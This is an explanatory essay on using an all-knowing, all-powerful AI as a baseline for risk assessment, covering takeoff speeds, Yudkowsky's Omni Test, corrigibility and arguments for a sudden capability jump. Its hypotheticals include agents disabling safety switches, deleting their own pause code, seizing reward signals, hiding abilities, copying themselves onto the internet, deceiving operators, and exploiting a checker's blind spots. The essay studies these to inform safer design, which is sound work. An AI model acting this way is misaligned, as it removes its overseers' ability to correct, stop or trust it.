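# Assuming a Suddenly All-Knowing, All-Powerful AI: Its Use as a Baseline for Risk Assessment

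## What the assumption says and three ways of using it

Anyone who assesses the risks of an AI system has to choose a baseline scenario, from which the analysis starts and against which they compare other scenarios and safeguards. Some analysts of advanced AI choose an extreme baseline, asking what would happen if an AI quickly came to know everything and could bring about any physical outcome it chose. Critics reply that no such machine can exist, or that AI grows more capable through intermediate stages that people can watch and learn from.

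Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run its chemistry laboratory. The agent would read the literature and the lab's notebooks, order reagents, schedule the robots and choose the next experiment. An analyst must judge whether the company can do this safely, and the judgment depends on how much knowledge and power the analyst assumes the agent has. If the agent knows what a good chemist knows and can act only through a purchasing account and six robot arms, the company needs fume hoods, spending limits and a person who checks the orders. These safeguards would be useless against an agent that knows everything and can do anything.

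### Knowledge, power and intelligence

Omniscience means knowing all facts, including the outcome of every available action. Total physical control, which many writers call omnipotence, means being able to bring about any physically possible outcome against all opposition. Both are idealisations that no physical system meets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), states the two together most starkly in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. There the AI suddenly knows all facts and can choose any outcome directly, without intermediate steps.

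Superintelligence is a weaker notion. It means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, but not necessarily omnipotent. According to the paper, nobody can be certain that it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will with nanobots. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, argues that no amount of computing power or memory would make an AI omniscient, because in some systems tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. An AI could still be far more capable than humans without being omniscient. A commenter on the essay gave the example of an AI equal to ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed.

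A superintelligence can be ignorant of something and still be impossible for a human to correct. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may well get the number wrong, but no human should expect to know in advance that its guess will be 10% too high, because the machine could use the same reasoning to correct the guess itself. Likewise, a superintelligent lab agent could misjudge the yield of a new reaction, but the lab's chemists couldn't tell beforehand whether its estimate was too high or too low.

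Intelligence must also be distinguished from power, and the definitions in Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, help. An agent's knowledge is what it can read with the access it starts with. Its control is the set of actions that its permissions, tools and physical access let it carry out. If two agents have the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses pass the test more often. So a lab agent that breaks into a supplier's database has gained control, and one that runs an assay has gained knowledge by spending time at the bench. Extra intelligence alone gives an agent neither control nor knowledge. Luuk adds that a highly intelligent agent that can neither act nor communicate has almost no effect on the world, while an unintelligent one with decisive authority can have a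 large effect. The extreme baseline sets knowledge and control to their maximum at once, so it does not address how an intelligent system would acquire them.

### Takeoff, self-improvement and strategic advantage

"Quickly" also has to be defined. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on takeoffs, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky's figure in 2008 was weeks or less, and Luuk counts anything up to a couple of weeks as fast. The exact cut-off matters less than the reason for having one, which is that outsiders have no time to respond to a takeoff that lasts minutes to weeks.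 The Arbital scenario is more extreme because the change is instantaneous.

The speed of AI progress is a separate question from its continuity. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, defines progress as continuous if people could have extrapolated it from earlier trends. All four combinations are possible. For example, growth can be fast and continuous, with the growth rate climbing along a predictable curve, perhaps over only a few months, or slow and discontinuous, with an unexpected jump during years of modest gains. In the laboratory, speed determines how long the staff have to act once they notice that the agent has become much better, while continuity determines whether tests on last year's agent are any guide to this year's.

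Even smooth growth in an AI's abilities can look like a jump to people watching its effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's long argument with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, while everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

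Many writers confusingly call a continuous takeoff "slow". In the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less time than an abrupt one, since AI tools contribute to AI research throughout, not just near the end. "Gradual" is a safer word. In a gradual takeoff, each new level of ability follows a slightly weaker one that is already in use, however little time passes between them.

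People usually expect a fast takeoff to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Better catalysts from the laboratory agent would not count unless they contributed to making better AI. Use of the term varies a lot. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work and even where the gains soon fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a loop that can run through people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, so a single program does not have to rewrite its own code. It reserves "autonomous" for the stronger case in which AI systems do much of the work with little human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about the far end of that range, where systems fully build their own successors,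 which the company thinks might raise the risk of humans losing control.

Ord's definition is too broad to imply anything about speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore separates two narrower claims that often share a name. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating even if human labour and computing power from outside stop growing. In an intelligence explosion, capability goes to infinity in finite time. The second is a property of equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. An analyst can accept that AI already speeds up AI research and still reject both claims.

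Speed matters largely because of what it could do to the balance of power. A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's phrase, is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. How large that lead must be depends on who the others are. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Total physical control would beat any opposition, whereas a decisive advantage has to beat only the opposition that exists.

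Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the same reading group, tested the idea on the American atomic monopoly of 1945. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. If it is that hard to tell in hindsight whether a real weapon gave a decisive advantage, estimates for a future AI should have wide margins. In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without them. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without gaining a decisive advantage, for example if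 its attack ruined civilisation and destroyed the AI as well.

### Forecast, design test and bounding case

These ideas go back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) that such a machine could design better ones and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good wanted this to happen, and opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky in 2001, and by 2008 Yudkowsky was arguing that the process, past a critical point, would reach superintelligence within weeks. Bostrom later set out the takeoff speeds and the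 idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his book, and judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. These are all predictions, and none requires an AI that is literally all-knowing. The literal version appears on Yudkowsky's Arbital page, where it serves a different purpose.

An extreme baseline can serve as a forecast, a design test or a bounding case, and the analyst at the chemistry company would have to do different work for each.

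Someone who uses the assumption as a forecast claims that something close to it will probably happen. The analyst then has to ask how likely the laboratory's agent, or a successor, is to go from competent to overwhelmingly capable within weeks, and whether it could turn new knowledge into physical effects that fast. Relevant evidence includes how much AI speeds up AI research and how long a synthesis takes at the bench. If the probability is tiny, most of the safety budget should go to more likely problems, such as a mislabelled solvent or a stolen password.

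In a design test, the analyst asks what the agent's program would do if the assumption came true, and requires a good design to stay harmless in that case, whether or not it ever arises. Yudkowsky's Omni Test is an example. Suppose the company has told the agent to maximise the number of successful syntheses per month. With a purchasing account and six robot arms, the agent orders reagents and runs experiments through the night. With unlimited power, the same instruction would give it reason to seize every other laboratory and get rid of the safety officer who halts runs for inspection. The analyst learns that, under the current instruction, the agent's limited power is serving as a safeguard.

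The assumption can serve as a bounding case, setting the upper limit of what is possible. If nothing worse than an all-knowing, all-powerful adversary can exist, then a safeguard that holds against one holds against every real system. Locked doors, a cut network cable and spending limits all fail by definition against total physical control, so any of the laboratory's safeguards that survive must depend on what the agent would choose to do. Heninger and Johnson note that whatever restricts the strongest possible mind also restricts anything less intelligent, so the laboratory's agent cannot predict what that mind could not.

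However, the bound holds only if more ability always means more danger, which is false for accidents. An omniscient agent would never mix two reagents without knowing that they explode together, but an ordinary one might. Even an agent that would behave perfectly with perfect knowledge therefore needs safeguards, such as a fume hood, when its knowledge is incomplete. A commenter on Arbital's page about efficiency made a similar complaint, that assuming an agent smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

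People often talk past each other by using evidence about the forecast to settle a dispute about the design. In the discussion under Arbital's page on the Omni Test, Christiano doubted it was worth making a system safe against one part becoming vastly more capable than the rest, because he did not expect large gaps to go unnoticed. Another participant asked what would keep the system safe if such a gap did open. A third remarked that Christiano seemed to be saying the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

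That remark seems right. If the laboratory's agent would hurt people given enough power, that stays true even when nobody expects it to get the power. But Christiano also had a point that whether it is useful to design for a large gap depends on how plausible large gaps are. A company has a limited budget for repairs, so evidence against the forecast can make a flaw a lower priority, though it cannot show that the flaw is absent.

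Such evidence matters even less when the assumption is used as an upper bound. A proof that no physical mind can be omniscient would show that the bound is loose, but the bound would remain valid. A loose bound is still a problem, because it leads assessors to reject every lock in the laboratory, including locks that would stop any agent anyone could build.

A scenario can also become somebody's baseline without any of these justifications. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2018) recalls giving the sudden arrival of an all-powerful superintelligence a probability of much less than 50%, but thinking about little else and only nominally considering the alternatives. Wulfsohn attributes much of this to the idea's emotional appeal, which gives analysts a reason to state which use they are making of the scenario.

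Government planners have a practice that falls somewhere between forecasting and design testing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without waiting for agreement on their probability. They look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and the study recommends treating forecasts of human-level AI in the same way. A takeoff lasting a few weeks could qualify as plausible if the arguments for it are good. Literal omniscience is not plausible, so an analyst who uses it in the laboratory's safety review has to treat it as a design test or a bound.

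## The case for the assumption as a test of AI designs

An AI design fails Yudkowsky's Omni Test if the AI would cause a disaster once it was all-knowing and all-powerful. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that only ignorance and weakness keep from hurting people. His April 2016 Arbital page applies the test to agents that act in the open-ended real world, so a chess program would be exempt.

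A design can pass even if the AI would not use unlimited power well, as long as it would avoid catastrophe or fail safely by pausing to ask its users what to do. Yudkowsky's policy is that designers should treat any destructive behaviour they can predict as a bug.

He gives two main reasons for the policy. Nobody can confidently set an upper limit on an advanced AI's power or on how fast it might act, and a predictable failure in the extreme case usually comes from a flaw that also matters in ordinary cases. Even if both are true, the flaw might not be worth fixing.

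### Confidence in limits

Any plan that keeps an AI safe by keeping it weak relies on guesses about what the AI cannot find out or do. The chemistry company might guess that its agent cannot log in to the building's control system, or that the night supervisor will always have a minute to cut the power. These guesses may well be right, but Yudkowsky argues that people have no good way to become extremely confident in them, so the agent's safety shouldn't depend on them.

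Much of the support for this view comes from computer security. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* contains a dialogue about a builder who locks a password-checking machine inside a fortress. The builder has proved mathematically that the machine's program can only reply "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer explains how to extract the password by timing the replies. The program compares each attempt with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. With enough attempts, an attacker can work out the first letter from the delays, then the second, and so on. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies, not their timing. The dialogue is invented, but researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on real web servers in 2003.

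An analyst who listed everything the lab agent could do would probably leave out something of this kind. Still, some limits are much firmer than others. The agent might persuade a supplier to make a forbidden delivery, but it cannot run on a computer without electricity. Yudkowsky accepts that it is reasonable to estimate an agent's real capabilities, and objects only to making the estimate the main reason for believing that the agent is safe.

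A harder problem for his argument is that people can't be very confident about an AI's goals either. If the company relies on the agent being harmless instead of weak, it has swapped one uncertain premise for another. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why testing doesn't settle the matter. Drawing balls from one barrel gives a statistical guarantee about the next ball from that barrel, but not about a different barrel, and an AI that has become much more capable may be a different barrel. A strategic AI could also behave well on purpose while it is weak. The page compares this to a stranger who is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over too.

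So months of good behaviour in the laboratory wouldn't show that the agent passes the Omni Test. The company would need evidence about how the agent makes its choices, for example from monitoring its reasoning. Being uncertain about the agent's limits is a good reason not to depend on them alone, but it doesn't make the agent's goals any easier to verify.

### What an impossible case can reveal

Yudkowsky's main analogy comes from spaceflight. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program had a serious bug, since correct code shouldn't blow up the rocket under any alignment. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, follow a similar rule. According to Arbital, they treat every crash as a security flaw, however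 exotic its cause, because a crash shows that the program can enter states its authors didn't intend.

The equivalent bug in an AI is a goal that gives good results only while the AI has few options. Suppose the lab agent that maximises successful syntheses can manage 40 a month with its present tools, and the chemists are pleased. Then it gains access to the safety system and finds it can manage 55 by disabling the switch that stops the robots when somebody opens the door. The agent still chooses by the same rule, but now that it has more options, a different plan scores highest.

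Arbital gives a partly formal version of this problem. Let U be the score that the AI maximises and V the value that people place on the result, with V = 0 if they never switch the AI on. Let *a* be the option with the highest expected U on a short list, and *b* the option with the highest expected U on a longer one. The dangerous case is then

E[V | *a*] > 0 and E[V | *b*] < 0.

When U is an imperfect stand-in for V, choosing the option with the highest U tends to select one where U overstates V, and a longer list of options offers more chances for a large overstatement. The Omni Test uses the longest list, every possible outcome, and removes the AI's uncertainty about which one scores best. If the highest-scoring outcome is terrible, then U and V differ in a way that might also cause trouble on a list of realistic length.

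The argument shows only a possibility. Even if the winner on the longest list is bad, the analyst doesn't know how long a list has to be before its winner is bad. The NASA analogy is also weaker than it looks, because planets can line up but no physical system can become omniscient. NASA's engineers also know what correct behaviour would be and can rewrite the code to produce it, whereas nobody has a complete specification of V to replace U.

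Some failures may exist only if the AI is all-knowing and all-powerful. Suppose the lab agent is safe because a chemist approves every order and every movement of the robots. Under the Omni Test, the agent could choose the finished compound without any intermediate steps, so the chemist would have nothing to approve. The design would fail the literal test because the test removes those steps, which physics guarantees in any real synthesis. A defender could reply that the agent should also refuse to use any new kind of action until somebody approves it, and Yudkowsky does recommend designs of that sort.

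### Pausing and permitted plans

Yudkowsky's main example is a sudden gain in ability. Usually, programmers watch the AI for unexpected gains and press a pause button if they see one. This assumes that no gain happens faster than a programmer can react. Yudkowsky prefers that the AI itself detect any gain that nobody has vetted and pause until somebody has, even if its developers have never seen a sharp gain within a single day. He concedes that a design might be unable to use unlimited power safely, but says the system should be able to notice that something odd has happened and save itself to disk.

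If the lab agent suddenly acquired administrator rights over a supplier's computers, it would stop before using them. It is harder to decide what counts as a gain in knowledge or power. The agent learns something from every paper it reads and every experiment it runs, and it would be useless if it paused each time. Its designers would have to set a threshold, and each of a series of small gains could fall below it.

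The pause must also remain in place after the gain in capability that triggers it. Arbital's page on context disasters gives the example of a block of code that detects bad thoughts, suspends the AI and lets programmers edit its goals. The code works throughout development, but a more advanced version of the AI realises that the code can only make it worse at achieving its current goals, and deletes it. A self-pausing agent therefore passes the Omni Test only if it has no reason to remove the pause.

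Yudkowsky also recommends conservative planning, in which designers list the kinds of plan the AI may use, with cautious rules about what counts as similar, instead of listing and forbidding the features of bad plans. For example, an agent limited to a list of permitted reagents would not order a new compound until a chemist added it, whereas a list of forbidden reagents could omit a dangerous compound that nobody had thought of.

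However, a list of permitted actions isn't enough to constrain an all-knowing AI, which could search millions of permitted orders for the one whose remote consequences suited it best, such as a delivery that would keep the safety inspector away. The list would have to cover the effects of a plan as well as the actions in it. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the AI doesn't even think about a domain until its programmers have approved it, so it wouldn't use an internet connection it suddenly gained.

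### Not building an opponent

Yudkowsky counts an AI's search for harmful actions as a bug, as well as the actions themselves. He thinks a design has already gone wrong if the AI is looking for a way around a security measure, even when everyone expects the search to find nothing. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a rule that an AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. The page compares breaking this rule to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

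On this view, a company that installs an off-switch should first ask how to build an agent that accepts the switch, and only then how to guard the switch. Building such an agent is hard because an agent can finish almost no task once somebody has switched it off. If the designers give the agent a goal of keeping the switch in existence, it would keep the switch but try to stop people from pressing it. If they make it want people to press the switch whenever they wish to, it has a reason to influence their wishes. If they tell it to shut down when somebody presses the switch, it could build a second agent to finish the job. The page calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

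An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the only goal of a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind current AI systems. But *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes corrigibility as especially difficult to train into an AI, and more difficult as AIs get smarter. Corrigibility has to carry over to new situations and new levels of ability, and the Omni Test takes both of these changes to an extreme.

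Yudkowsky still wants designers to build barriers around an AI, but as the second of two stages. First they assume that every barrier will fail, and they design an agent that would stay harmless anyway. Then they assume that this design has failed, and they add barriers that would stop an agent with realistic powers. For instance, an agent designed not to try to contact the outside world might still run inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A nuclear power plant has a containment shell for the same reason, even though the plant is designed to keep the core from melting.

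The test assumes an all-knowing, all-powerful AI only in its first stage, so it gives no reason to discard a lock that would stop any agent people could build. This answers much of the objection that every safeguard looks worthless against such an AI.

Many critics accept this order. In the discussion under the 2019 post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the preferred solution is an AI that tries to do what people want. He would try to secure the world against a hostile and far more powerful AI only if every other approach failed. But *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts detection ahead of prevention and claims that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. If that is right, the second stage deserves more of the effort than Yudkowsky gives it.

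### When only one part becomes omniscient

Christiano's doubts about designing for large gaps in ability began with a question under the Arbital page. He asked whether everything had to stay safe even if one subsystem, or one of the world's many AIs, became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one. He expected others to ask how anyone could know that the real gap would be small enough, if the design fails when the gap is large enough. He didn't find this objection compelling, because people can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

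Yudkowsky answered yes. If a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets too much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit A, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way. He suspected that Christiano was treating problems like this as special cases of a larger problem that Christiano wasn't worried about.

Suppose the chemistry company uses one AI to propose experiments and another to check them for hazards. If the proposer improves much faster than the checker, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. Scott Garrabrant discusses this kind of failure in *Robustness to Scale*, which is related to the Omni Test but is later and milder. Garrabrant wants an AI design to keep working, or at least to fail gracefully, when its abilities grow, when they shrink and when one part outgrows another.

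A commenter on the post was less concerned about uneven growth, because developers can often measure relative abilities and a single training step rarely changes a model much. Another pointed out that proposing and checking are different tasks, so training could improve one side faster than the other. The checker's average performance could also be misleading. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes game-playing systems that were superhuman overall but highly vulnerable to opponents who looked for their weaknesses.

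Yudkowsky's remedy doesn't quite meet his own standard. If A instantly became omniscient and omnipotent, B would have no time to notice and no power to intervene. B can detect the change only if A pulls ahead slowly enough, which is close to what Christiano was assuming. Alternatively, A could be built to stop itself when it gets ahead. The system's safety would then come from A's design, with B as a fallback.

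### The price of passing

Fixing every exotic failure takes a lot of work, and Arbital acknowledges that it would be a poor use of resources for an ordinary word processor, whose developers can wait for a customer to complain. Arbital puts advanced AI in the same category as space probes and the software for a reactor's control rods, where the builders can't wait for a failure before fixing it.

A critic in the discussion below that page replied that AI researchers face a different choice. Some approaches to controlling AI have flaws that would probably rule them out in practice, such as making the AI 100 times as expensive to run. Others have flaws that look troubling only to someone with a security mindset. Working on the second kind of flaw leaves less time for the first, so researchers have to choose which kind of failure to risk. The critic preferred to find some workable approaches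 first and become stricter later, and guessed that this would also have been sensible in the early days of cryptography.

Shah made a similar point about the Omni Test when a commenter defended it in the 2019 discussion. He agreed that a design which survives a sudden gain in ability is better, all else equal, but thought such a design would take a lot more time and effort to produce. Whether people have that time is an empirical question, and delay could do harm if advanced AI would reduce other risks to humanity. He said that his relative optimism assumed continuous progress and that he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a sudden jump.

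I think the critics are right about priorities, at least while no workable design exists. Perfecting a lab agent's response to omniscience makes little sense if nobody can afford to run the agent. But the space-probe comparison becomes stronger as AI systems gain authority to take actions that people can't undo, because a known flaw in the agent's goals shouldn't then be left for later.

### Trained networks

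Yudkowsky's question of why the programmers don't write different code applies only if they wrote the relevant code. The developers of a neural network write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network gives good outputs. They may never get a formal guarantee about what the network would do with unlimited power. In that case, people might have to accept systems that would be deadly only if omnipotent, and rely on their considerable control over the kind of computation a network performs.

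*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about such a network. The language model has no memory between runs, can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time, and has no preference for acting in the real world. Its user asks for a better way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short program that would ask the model for ideas, then for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code. The user doesn't run the program, but if it had run, the repeated calls might have formed a far more capable system that pursued paperclips without limit.

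The model gave this reply because it had learned to give good answers, and a program of this kind was a good answer to the question. It had no hidden wish for this to happen. Training hadn't taught it to avoid such a reply, because training can't penalise a response to an input it never included. The story is fiction, but it illustrates why a list of a model's deficiencies is a weak guarantee of safety. A larger model may not have some of these deficiencies, and other software can make up for the rest. However, several of the limits in the story, such as the lack of memory, come from how the model works, and making it bigger wouldn't by itself remove them.

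The Omni Test is also hard to define for a network, though it is easy to define for AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody could ever build it. Its creator, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the reward and use it to train the agent. According to Arbital, Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal for itself. Everyone could check this against AIXI's formula, which states what the agent maximises.

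A trained network has no such formula. Its behaviour depends on its inputs, and no input amounts to knowing every fact. Developers could train a larger network, but it might behave differently from the original. They could tell the original network that it is omnipotent, but they would learn only how it responds to being told so. They could apply the test to the goal they were training for, but the network may have learned a different goal that gave the same results in training. The critic on Arbital's page thought this last problem should be treated separately from the problem of a badly chosen goal.

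A workable version of the test would make smaller changes to a complete system, which includes the network and the software and tools around it. The chemistry company could give its agent a test copy of the building's control system, more computing time and the answers to questions it normally has to ask, and see whether its choices become worse. Each experiment would have a definite result, but only for the range tested, so the company would still have to make claims about how far the agent's abilities could grow.

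Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security that motivates much of the case for this test. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he considers raising a child a better analogy for training a network, because training has no adversary like a hacker. Few parents could say whether their child would stay harmless with unlimited power, and they raise children without knowing. But a child will never have that power, while AI developers are trying to make their systems more capable.

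Greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models of many sizes on several classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, the larger models were not consistently harder to fool. These results come from deliberate attacks on classifiers, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do with more power.

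### Comparing designs that fail

If every useful design fails the Omni Test, a pass-or-fail result doesn't help the chemistry company choose which agent to buy. An agent that always switches itself off would pass, but it wouldn't make any compounds. Arbital warns about strict filters in another context, with the example of someone who tries to write a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts correctly. None of the code passes, and eventually somebody lowers the standard.

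One alternative is to measure how much optimisation a design can withstand before it goes wrong. Many developers train AI systems against a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgments of the system's outputs. If the system optimises too hard, it finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. *The Sweet Lesson*, which argues for safety methods that improve with more computing power, cites experiments in which larger reward models reduced this gap while the system being trained stayed the same size. Two designs could both fail at the limit and still differ a lot on this measure. However, a ranking of designs by this measure might not hold far outside the range of the experiments. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* warned that even properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only over some orders of magnitude.

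Ranking designs by how they would perform if omniscient can also put them in the wrong order. Garrabrant describes an AI that acts only on its predictions of what people would approve of. If those predictions were perfect, it would take only actions those people approved of. If they were slightly worse, its errors could multiply as it based predictions on other predictions, until it was pursuing something close to a random goal. A company that looked only at the omniscient case would rate this design highly, even though the version it installed would not be omniscient.

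Writing down which assumption each design needs is probably more useful. One lab agent might be safe as long as it can't reach the internet, and another as long as it can't predict which requests a tired chemist will approve without reading. Both fail the Omni Test, but the company can keep the first agent offline much more reliably than it can keep its chemists alert. Garrabrant accepts that people may have to build systems that aren't robust to large gains in ability, but asks that they at least realise they are doing so.

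## The case for expecting a sudden jump

If people build AI systems that can't safely handle a large gain in ability, it matters a lot whether such a gain is coming. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all thought it likely. Yudkowsky has since made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

These arguments require only a machine so far ahead of humanity that nobody could stop it, not an all-knowing one. If the chemistry company's agent locked the staff out of their building, it would make no practical difference to them whether the agent knew everything or just far more than they did.

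The argument has five premises, though no single author sets out exactly this list:

1. AI systems can take over AI research.
2. Each advance speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down.
3. AI can become far more capable than any human.
4. The first AI to pull ahead, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The leader can turn that advantage into physical power.

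### How research could run away

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, with each invention making later ones possible. Yudkowsky expected the transformation to happen within weeks of a critical point, driven by extra computing power and the AI's own research. Astral Codex Ten summarizes his estimate as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

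Yudkowsky explained why he expected such speed most clearly in a partly hypothetical argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected the density of transistors on a chip to keep doubling every year and a half, even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine researchers who think a million times as fast as humans. They would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and through the years between Socrates' birth and Turing's death in less than 21 hours. He argued that they would no longer need a year and a half to produce the next chip, because that figure reflects how much thinking human engineers can do in that time.

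Dividing it by a million gives 47 seconds. Nobody should take that figure literally, because somebody still has to manufacture the chip, and Astral Codex Ten notes that inputs other than thought would become the limit. But the example undermines forecasts that extend a trend in human research past the point where humans stop doing the research.

Fast researchers aren't enough for a runaway, because the problems also get harder. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the threshold for a runaway to the one in nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a single neutron starts a chain of about 100 before the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand generations. Adding a little uranium is enough to cross the threshold,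 even though the individual neutrons behave as before.

AI research would run away similarly if each improvement helped AI systems find more than an equal amount of further improvement. The analogy shows that a small change could be enough to start this, but not that AI research is near the threshold. Whether it is near depends on how fast the problems get harder, which some economists try to estimate with growth equations.

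Yudkowsky and Soares also think there might be no public warning. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they see a "decent chance" that AI development will get out of control once AIs can automate all of AI research, and say this could happen quietly inside one laboratory. In 2021, Yudkowsky sketched a case in which a company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then lets the next version work on itself. Excited by the results, the company gives the system ten times as much computing time. The new system works out that it should hide its abilities, and builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky offered this as a possibility that nobody had ruled out, and complained that people tend to treat his examples as the whole of his view.

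A sudden jump could also happen without AI doing any of the research. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power to train than today's language models. It guesses that taking this approach from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would require very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, which at the upper end is thirty people working for a year. It acknowledges that this belief is unusual.

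### Precursors that change little

Skeptics usually reply that a slightly worse AI will come first and change the world enough for everyone to notice. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Physicists in Chicago had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only about an hour before they had the first one that could.

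One of his reasons was that deception has a threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. It loses that reason once it can hide everything.

Regulation could also keep weaker systems from having much effect. Yudkowsky said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

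These examples show that similar technology needn't have similar effects. However, Yudkowsky chose them, and somebody else could choose chess programs, which improved along a fairly smooth curve. His forecast is also hard to test in advance, because both he and someone who expects no takeoff at all would predict years of ordinary economic growth.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The most discussed evidence for a threshold comes from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains contain the same main structures, and humans have no special module for engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the main difference in gross anatomy is size, with human brains three or four times as large. Brains grew in small steps, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees can't get even part of the way. If a modest change to a brain can have such a large effect, a modest change to an AI might too.

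Brain size alone wouldn't have predicted the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. So a series of uneventful increases doesn't guarantee that the next one will be uneventful.

The timing also looks sudden. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten rightly calls this comparison forced, since there is no reason why AI research should progress at the same relative pace as evolution.

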